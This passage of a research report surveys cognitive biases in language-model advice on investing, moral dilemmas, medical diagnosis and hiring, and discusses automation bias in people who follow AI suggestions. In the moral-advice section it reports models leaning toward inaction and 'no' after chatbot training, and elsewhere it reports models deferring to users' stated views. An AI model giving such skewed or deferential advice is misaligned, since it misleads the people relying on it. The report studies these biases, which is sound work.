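- **Trend chasing:** Up to 28% of the money went into the three stocks that investors had traded most in the previous three months, compared with 9% in the world fund.
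- **Active investment:** Over 51% went into individual stocks or funds whose managers try to beat the market. The world fund simply follows an index.
- **Cost:** The recommended funds charged higher fees.

A check with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the same five risks, with even greater concentration in a few sectors and higher fees. These models are also old by now.

The world fund is a reasonable standard for diversification and cost but a poor one for fit, because it consists entirely of stocks and a cautious 50-year-old may need bonds or cash. The models did respond to clients' willingness to take risk. In one case, the share in the most-traded stocks was under 1% for clients with low willingness and 38% for those with high willingness. But willingness to take risk is not a reason to concentrate in a few popular stocks, because doing so adds risk that a client could avoid by diversifying,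 usually without giving up expected return.

The extra risk did not clearly reduce returns between July 2023 and January 2025. After adjusting for volatility, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did about as well as the world fund, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the good results to a boom in technology stocks, so a fall in that sector could have reversed them.

Telling ChatGPT what to avoid only partly helped. When the client refused to pay management fees, the fees did not fall significantly, and 48% of the money still went into active investments. A broader instruction to avoid poor diversification, concentration and active management worked better. It reduced trend chasing to about the level of the world fund, but US companies still made up about 80% of the stocks. Clients also have to know the common mistakes already to give this instruction, and so have less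 need of the advice.

### Advice after a market fall

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how models advise the same client before and after a market fall. The drawdown result from CFA Institute is the closest evidence, but it is about evaluating an investment, not a client's decision to sell.

A direct test could describe a client whose portfolio is worth $80,000 and vary only whether the client paid $60,000 or $100,000 for it. Apart from tax, the purchase price should not affect whether the client keeps the investments. If a model recommended selling more often in one version, it would be responding to the gain or loss rather than to the client's prospects. A second test could keep the purchase price constant and change the client's timeline, which should affect the advice.

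A model that passed the first test could still cause harm by relying heavily on self-reported risk tolerance. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets rise and understate it after losses. Suppose a client has $80,000 in stocks and $20,000 in bonds, and stocks fall by 30%, leaving $76,000. The client now reports a moderate tolerance instead of an aggressive one, and the model cuts stocks to half of the portfolio. If stocks then return to their old level and bonds don't change, the client ends up with about $92,300 instead of $100,000. Selling would be right if the client had lost a job and might soon need the money, so a good advisor would ask what had changed before recommending a sale.

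## How far the experiments carry over to systems in use

The experiments described so far show that an irrelevant detail can change a model's answer to a written case, but they do not by themselves show that models' biases harm people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people ask a model about their symptoms and 10% mention a friend's reassurance. If the remark changes the advice in 10% of those cases, a quarter of the changes make the advice worse, and 60% of patients follow the advice, then 150 people are worse off. Experiments with written cases usually measure only how often the remark changes the advice.

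The argument that biases cause harm has four premises: the effect is real, current models show it, it occurs in ordinary use, and it makes outcomes worse. The evidence is good for the first premise, mixed for the second, and limited for the last two.

### What a bias rate means

*The Bias is in the Details*, from September 2025, tested 45 models for eight biases. It used 220 scenario templates, filled each with 25 sets of names and numbers, and presented every case at five levels of detail, collecting more than 2.8 million answers. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of answers that matched a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model.

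These percentages do not show how often an irrelevant detail changed an answer, because the scenarios had no control version without the detail. In one example, the user recalls a friend's story about an emergency landing and asks whether flying or driving is safer, and the answer "driving" counts as biased. If a model chose driving 30% of the time without the story and 35% with it, the story would have shifted its answers by five percentage points, but the study would report 35%.

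Random guessing can also produce a high bias rate. In another example, people start laughing as the user enters a room, and the unbiased answer is that this is neither good nor bad. The other two options count as biased, so a model that picked at random would have a rate of 67%. Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate for this bias was 79%, so poor comprehension may explain much of its score. Some answers that the study counts as biased are also reasonable, such as guessing that the person in overalls is the electrician and the one in smart clothes is the therapist, since clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

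The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for estimating how much advice is wrong.

### Inaction and "no" in moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used a stronger design, with human participants and reworded questions. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans first responded to 22 dilemmas. In the nine that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to report unethical practices, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

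Answering "no" to "Should I act?" is advice to do nothing, so a preference for inaction can look the same as a preference for the word "no". The researchers therefore reworded the dilemmas in a second study with 474 people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", and answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, but people did not. The preference for inaction also persisted. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

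The contradictory answers are clearly an error. The preference for inaction is more debatable, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The researchers asked models either to advise people or to emulate people's decisions. Emulation raises the same problem as the clinician personas in the medical tests, because a model that correctly predicts a biased decision has not necessarily given biased advice. However, Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the biases appeared across different ways of prompting.

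A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version showed neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot training produced the biases in Llama 3.1, but it does not show which part of the training caused them or whether the same is true of other companies' models.

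Other biases may have other origins. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) names three: human errors in the training text, training on ratings from biased people, and the architecture. The architecture can create order effects regardless of the training text, because models process each token using only the tokens before it.

### Yes-or-no answers in newer models

Newer models do not all lean towards "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, using 1.35 million requests. A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, and Huang varied each separately.

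Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias. When the prompt listed "yes" before "no", the model answered "no" more than 95% of the time, so it endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". When the prompt listed "no" first, the gap was about 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, measures the model's bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, 21 points, measures its bias toward the option listed last.

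GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the same test, with a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. But when the labels A and B replaced "yes" and "no", its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. A developer who reversed the question without also changing the labels would have missed this preference.

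The gaps were largest in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. A low average gap can therefore mean that wording has little effect on a model's choices, or only that the model strongly favored one option in most dilemmas. Huang concluded that GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was robust, but that Gemini 3 Flash had a low average because it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas and had two biases that partly cancelled out.

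Two studies of older models support the concern about answer formats. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments did not hold up. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English.

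The best objection to this evidence is that people usually ask for advice rather than a one-word verdict. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their answers. Two other models classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of the two courses fairly well (median correlation 0.87). Much of the yes–no bias may therefore disappear in written replies, but it still matters for software that acts on a single word.

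Free text does not remove every bias, however, since GPT-4's large framing effect in the lung cancer case appeared in free-text answers.

### Memorised problems and reversed effects

Memorisation can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one. Jev, the decision model from the legal experiments, solved a well-known probability problem but failed an adapted version.

Models show anchoring on new questions as well as famous problems. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested models on questions that DeepSeek-R1 generated from a few human-written examples. Researchers selected and refined 100 of these and checked that the models did not already know the answers. Some questions first asked whether a quantity was above or below a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Others mentioned an unrelated number, such as a slot machine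 result, before asking for an estimate, such as a pelican's weight. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37% of the comparison questions but only 13% of those with an unrelated number. The test probably exaggerates anchoring in ordinary advice, because a model that does not know the answer has little to rely on besides the number it was given.

The direction of an effect is harder to generalise than its existence. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 vignettes from the collection by Malberg and colleagues. It scored each bias as positive if answers moved in the typical human direction and negative if they moved the other way, with a maximum of 1.

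Anchoring was the only bias that went in the human direction in all seven models, with an average shift of 0.16. Framing went in the opposite direction in all seven, with an average of −0.34, or about a third of the answer scale. Loss aversion and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing belief) also leaned the opposite way, but five vignettes per bias were too few to establish this.

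Malberg and colleagues tested older models with the same collection and found mostly human-like biases. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with their own scenarios and found that unfavourable wording made advice more cautious, as one would expect in people. The reversal may therefore depend on the models or on the five framing vignettes that Kraishan used. Until that is clear, a user who assumes that a model shares human biases could correct its advice in the wrong direction.

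### Model size and reasoning

Larger models are generally less biased, but the improvement is uneven. The abstract of *The Bias is in the Details* states that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion gives a reduction of "up to 39.5%", which is a different claim. The effect of size is clearer among models from one company. The table shows the share of biased answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters.

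| Bias | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (relying on a vivid example) | 35.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Confirmation | 59.7% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Anchoring | 43.7% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into an ambiguous event) | 78.9% | 29.4% | 36.2% | 12.6% |
| Framing | 70.4% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 18.2% |
| Avoiding a gamble with a possible loss | 59.0% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 22.6% |
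| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 54.1% | 41.8% | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | 57.2% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 41.3% |
| Average | 57.3% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 20.0% |

Availability and confirmation bias almost disappeared in the larger models, but judging by stereotype did not decrease. The average across biases stopped improving at 32 billion parameters. Larger models were also better at resisting patients' wrong diagnoses in the medical tests, but Bini and colleagues found that size reduced biases in beliefs but not in preferences.

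The reasoning model had a lower rate than Qwen2.5-32B for all eight biases, with the largest drop for framing. Reasoning models do not always have lower rates, however. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 26.2%, compared with 26.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Kraishan's more controlled test found no benefit from reasoning. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from four companies, and the average size of the biases, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). However, some models reasoned very little, so longer reasoning might still reduce the biases. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

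Reasoning does seem to reduce biases that come from the answer format. In Huang's tests, it brought the yes–no gap closer to zero by 31 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28 in the newer Claude Opus 5. Haiku 4.5 is the model whose biases did not shrink in Kraishan's test. With maximum reasoning, all of Opus 5's format biases were small. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

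*CogBias* found a similar contrast when it tested instructions meant to reduce bias on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Without the instructions, the models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. The instructions greatly reduced this preference but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment problems such as anchoring, where irrelevant details had shifted the models' answers by about 3 to 8 points.

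The researchers also reduced bias by changing the models' internal activity. They identified patterns that distinguished prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts discouraging it, then adjusted those patterns while the model answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, which suggests that the biases don't come only from how the prompts are worded. But in Qwen, the correction for judgment biases lowered scores on other tests by up to 19 points.

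Other tests on models from 2026 only partly fit this pattern. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small preference for the first job applicant in their audit, but vivid details still often misled the models in Nadkarni and Omar's diagnosis test, where the models ran without reasoning.

### Ordinary use

Even a large effect in a current model may be rare in practice. Researchers write vignettes to include the detail that triggers a bias, but real users may seldom mention that detail or may surround it with other information. In *The Bias is in the Details*, a more detailed prompt cut availability bias from 27.8% of answers to 12.9%. But added detail raised overattribution from 33.3% to as much as 47.7%, so longer and more natural messages would not necessarily make advice less biased.

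Products also differ from the models that researchers test. Huang sent each request separately and without tools. Only the Gemini models received a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. A chatbot may have a system prompt, a memory of earlier conversations and access to a search engine, any of which could weaken or strengthen a bias. Users also may not be able to tell from the setting they choose how much a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of Huang's requests. Huang also documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, so a test result can become outdated without any visible update.

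The experiments only partly resemble ordinary use. Cheung and colleagues adapted dilemmas that real people had posted, but still chose the questions themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a released product, ChatGPT Health, but with invented patients. None of the studies discussed here measured how often biasing details occur in real conversations or followed users to see what happened afterward.

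A company with access to conversation records could fill much of this gap. It could draw a random sample of requests for advice, count how many contain a friend's opinion or a one-sided statistic, and rerun those requests with only that detail changed. Rerunning the original requests unchanged would show how much of the difference was noise. This would measure how often such details change the advice in ordinary use, but not how the changed advice affects users.

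### Effects on decisions and outcomes

A changed recommendation matters only if someone acts on it. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the moral advice study, told Dolan that the study did not test how people respond to the biased advice. A dissertation by Wolff partly addresses this question. In nine moral dilemmas that involved sacrificing someone, advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to follow it, while advice to choose the greater good had little effect. In 20 everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's choices. Advice from an AI was about as persuasive as advice from a person.

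If rule-based advice is more persuasive, a model that leans towards inaction may influence people most when following the rule means doing nothing. But Wolff tested the effect of advice in general. To measure the effect of a bias, an experiment would have to give some people a model's biased advice and others an unbiased version, then compare their decisions.

A decision changed by a bias may also be no worse than the original. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often work well, so whether to remove a bias should depend on how well it works in practice. In the stock forecasts, for example, the training that stopped a model from projecting recent returns forward also made its average forecast far too high.

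This objection is strongest for preferences and moral choices, which often have no agreed right answer, and weaker when results later become known. Comparison with past returns showed that GPT-4o gave the latest week too much weight, and a hospital could compare a model's triage advice with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Unlike a difference between answers to two vignettes, such comparisons would show whether a bias makes advice worse.

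## How a user's bias and a model's bias compound

People who ask a model for advice usually have their own biases. The user's bias and the model's bias compound when the user's final judgment is more biased with the model's advice than without it. Experiments clearly show that people often follow biased or wrong advice. Researchers know much less about how far a user's bias carries over into a model's answer, and the few experiments that studied both biases together used AI systems other than language models.

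### A simple model

Suppose an investor expects a fund to return 15% next year when the evidence supports 5%. The investor's own bias, h, is 10 percentage points. The model's bias is m, and the investor gives the advice a weight w, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely):

final bias = (1 − w) × h + w × m

The model's bias can depend on how the investor asks. Let m0 be the model's bias after a neutral question, and k the share of the investor's bias that carries over through the wording. Then:

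m = m0 + k × h

The table gives three cases in which the investor weighs the advice and their own view equally (w = 0.5).

| Model's own bias (m0) | Carry-over (k) | Bias of the advice (m) | Investor's final bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
| −6 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 14 | 12 |

When an optimistic investor asks a pessimistic model a neutral question, the advice cuts the investor's error from 10 points to 2. If the investor instead writes that the fund is bound to beat the market, and 80% of this optimism carries over into the model's answer, the same model gives slightly optimistic advice and the error falls only to 6. If the model is already optimistic, the same message leads to advice that increases the error to 12.

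The final judgment is an average of the investor's view and the advice, so it becomes more optimistic only if m is greater than h. For a positive h, compounding therefore requires

m0 > (1 − k) × h

Without carry-over, the model's own bias would have to exceed the investor's 10 points to make the investor more biased. With a carry-over of 0.8, it only has to exceed 2 points. The weight w does not appear in the condition because it determines how much the advice changes the investor's judgment, but not in which direction. A strong enough opposite bias can also do harm by overshooting. If m were −40, the investor would end up 15 points too pessimistic.

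Errors can build up over repeated conversations. If the investor with the optimistic model starts the next conversation with a bias of 12 points, they finish it with a bias of 13.8 and finish the one after that with 15.4. The bias keeps rising towards m0/(1 − k), or 30 points, where the advice matches the investor's own estimate. This assumes the investor never learns the fund's actual return. Learning it would normally slow or reverse the process.

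The formula is a simplification. People may give more weight to advice that agrees with them, in which case w would rise with k.

### From the user's message to the model's answer

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, from August 2026, tested whether a biased message from a user makes a model more biased. The researchers gave eight older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, paired scenarios for nine biases. The models answered each pair with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message expressing one of the nine biases. The study used 24,300 combinations of scenario and biased message, and scored the size of each bias from 0 to 1, ignoring its direction.

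Biased messages raised the average score in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05 from starting levels of 0.34 to 0.44. But neutral messages also raised it in seven models, usually by more. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.35 without a message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one. Most of the increase therefore came from having any earlier message. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both kinds of message lowered the score, from 0.39 to 0.29 after a neutral one and 0.33 after a biased one.

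A user's bias did not specifically increase the same bias in the models. For instance, a message that showed loss aversion did not raise a model's loss aversion more than a message that showed some other bias did. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, was the only bias that increased in all eight models, and it increased whichever bias the user expressed.

The study measured whether a biased user makes a model more sensitive to irrelevant details, not whether the model adopts the user's view, so these results do not show that k is small. Each score compares a model's answers to two versions of a scenario, and both answers follow the same user message. If a user writes that such projects always finish early, and the model's two estimates fall from 10 and 8 weeks to 7 and 5, each estimate has moved three weeks toward the user's view, but the gap between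 them is still two weeks.

The medical consultations with insistent patients come closer to measuring the carry-over, k. The models in those consultations differed widely in how far they deferred to the patient, and k probably differs just as much between models in other fields. An investor or patient could keep k low by asking a neutral question before giving an opinion.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

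There is stronger evidence that bias passes from model to user. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 US adults from an online research platform screen resumes for 16 occupations. Most had little or no hiring experience. Each task showed five male candidates, four of them about equally qualified and the fifth clearly unqualified. Names and memberships suggested that two of the four were white and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

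Participants first chose job candidates without advice and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set these recommendations in advance, with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The moderate level was based on tests of three real language models that rank resumes. The table shows how often each group of choices favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs.

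| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

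Participants showed almost no racial preference without advice, so h was close to zero and the final bias was about w × m0. Judging by the figures, the weight w was about 0.8 for the severely biased recommendations and about 1 for the moderately biased ones. An employer whose recruiters are fair on average could therefore end up with decisions almost as biased as its software.

Several features of the experiment probably made participants rely more on the AI's recommendations. The candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. They also saw only three sets of recommendations, which made a pattern hard to notice. Real recruiters see many more candidates and may lose their jobs over bad choices. However, previous hiring experience did not clearly change how participants responded to the AI.

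Participants' own accounts were a poor guide to how much they relied on the advice. Among those who said the recommendations were not important to them, severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4% when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. An employer should therefore not rely on a recruiter's claim that the software had no influence.

One possible remedy is to make people think about bias before they choose candidates. In half the sessions, participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and social status. When they did, they were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the remedy is promising but unproven.

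### Wrong advice to physicians

Automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's suggestions, leads to errors of commission, in which a professional follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*).

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested whether physicians follow a model's wrong advice, which is called an error of commission. The trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases and could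 choose whether to consult the model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

Physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it shows that training did not prevent the effect, but it cannot show whether training reduced it. The errors were also deliberate mistakes rather than a bias. A bias could do more damage across many patients by pushing every case in the same direction.

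Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so the problem is not specific to machines. The practical difference may be scale, since one model can give the same biased advice in thousands of hospitals.

A newer experiment separates following a model's error from making the same error independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could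 see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not.

The comparison with hidden suggestions suggests that seeing the advice accounted for about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that in the rest the physician and the assistant would have made the same mistake anyway. Without that comparison, the researchers might have blamed automation bias for all 55.8%. The 17-point difference could also be chance (p = 0.09), because the study was small. Its cases were deliberately difficult, and overall the physicians did better with the assistant than without it.

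Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. A classification test could barely distinguish the two groups' notes, and the physicians' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians did not just copy the chatbot. But the comparison did not test how they responded to wrong advice, and similar notes could also mean that the physicians and the chatbot mostly agreed.

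### The model's choice of words

A model's advice can also mislead people who would have been right without it, even when its facts are correct. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, with 162 online participants who said they had medical training or experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers.

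Across the models, an average of 2.8% of all answers changed from right to wrong. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small version of Llama. Changes from wrong to right were more common for every model, at 10% to 26% of answers.

Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model was right. In one example, a patient had earwax but could hear well. The participant first gave the correct answer, then changed it because the model had mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, because the text drew attention to a possible harm.

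The study is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of advice in general. Each participant read only one analysis of a question, so the human experiment did not compare two ways of expressing the same information. Some people may also change a right answer when they get a second chance, whatever they read in between. The participants explained their changes only after seeing the correct answer, so hindsight may have influenced their explanations. Cheng and colleagues did vary the wording while keeping the information constant, but the decision-makers in that test were language models.

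A better experiment would give physicians the same recommendation with either a survival rate or a death rate. If the model used whichever statistic the patient used, a frightened patient who asked about the death rate could get a frightening answer, and the framing would affect the physician or patient through both the question and the answer.

### Mammograms and missed cancers

Research on other AI systems found automation bias before language models were widely used. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

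| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm from bad advice, because right suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Sánchez adds that the suggestions' 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients.

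A smaller study shows errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Seeing no mark seems to have reassured them. A language model that leaves a dangerous illness off its list of possible diagnoses could reassure a doctor in the same way.

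### When the person and the AI are both biased

Most of these experiments measured or planted an error in the advice but paid little attention to the person's own bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied both. In the experiment, 46 laypeople decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease that begins with similar symptoms. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI classifier's suggestion, and could then revise their answer.

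The human bias was base-rate neglect. Colds are far more common than dengue, and someone who ignores this will diagnose dengue too often. The researchers trained one classifier on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another on data with too many cases of dengue, which led the second to also suggest dengue too often.

The biased classifier and the participants' base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The biased classifier also made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the AI, while the balanced one made it easier. In the formula, h and m0 were in the same direction. The classifier received only symptoms, not the participants' opinions, so k was zero. The biases might compound more with a chatbot if users also told it that they suspected dengue.

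The experiment was small and used artificial patients and training data. After registering their plan, the researchers also decided to analyse how answers changed over repeated cases, so that part of the evidence is exploratory.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) had already found that biased AI can amplify human biases in judgments of emotion, motion and social matters. Von Felten and colleagues say this work highlighted feedback loops like the one in the investor example, where bias grows as the person and the AI keep interacting. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias in the Loop* that Glickman and Sharot found more amplification between people and AI than between people.

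Beck and colleagues describe another feedback loop, which runs through training data. People often correct an AI's suggested labels, and developers then train new systems on the result. If the reviewers leave biased suggestions uncorrected, the next system is trained on them as correct answers, and its m0 may rise even though people reviewed every batch.

### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. This works only if the reviewer notices the error, would not have made the same one, and has the time and authority to correct it. The experiments give reason to doubt each of these conditions.

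Biases are hard to notice because a reviewer normally sees one answer to one version of a case. A recruiter who reads that the first of two nurses is the stronger candidate cannot see that the model would have chosen the other if the order had been reversed. High error rates can also go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent test, described by Sánchez, found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not have worked out these rates.

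Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters too. A radiologist can check a marked area on an image by looking at it. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the reviewer may trust the text to save effort. This hypothesis is untested. Having the system explain its answer may not help, since a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer as much as in a right one.

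Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted an AI detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

A reviewer who notices most mistakes still offers little protection against those that people and models share. In the Spanish consultations, physicians who could not see the assistant's wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis 38.8% of the time. If that rate held elsewhere, about 39 of every 100 wrong suggestions would get past a reviewer who was not influenced by the advice, and about 56 would get past one who saw it. Many biases in language models resemble human ones, so shared errors may be common. For example,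 a recruiter who favors candidates from famous employers is unlikely to question a model's recommendation that reflects the same bias.

Adding another reviewer helps less than it might seem if both have seen the same model suggestion. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers can then overstate the quality of their work, because the suggestion has influenced them all. It would be better for at least one reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the model's answer. Cheng and colleagues used this order, and about 90% of participants who were right at first kept their answer when the model was wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the recommendations appeared next to the resumes, and participants mostly followed them. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly, but an experiment could easily test both orders on the same task.

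Reviewers correct fewer mistakes when each correction takes more work. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it, but the study only measured these attitudes, so it does not show that making people more sceptical would help.

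The task was simple and had clear right answers, which should have made errors easier to correct than in medicine or hiring. A hospital creates the same kind of extra work when it asks doctors to write a justification for rejecting a model's advice but not for accepting it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference.

An organisation can measure whether its reviewers are an effective safeguard. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the system and testing their skills without it. A low override rate could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. The organisation could also plant a few known errors among the real suggestions, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they affect anyone. To test for bias in particular, it should plant answers produced by changing an irrelevant detail in the case.

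### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as one example of such a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

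These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. EU lawmakers postponed the deadlines in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

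Article 14 deals most directly with the reviewer's authority, requiring that the reviewer be able to override the system. That matters in an organisation where staff would otherwise have to follow the software. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were also free to reject the recommendations, and mostly did not. Article 14 sets no minimum time for each decision, so an employer could let a recruiter reverse any recommendation but allow only a few seconds to consider each one.

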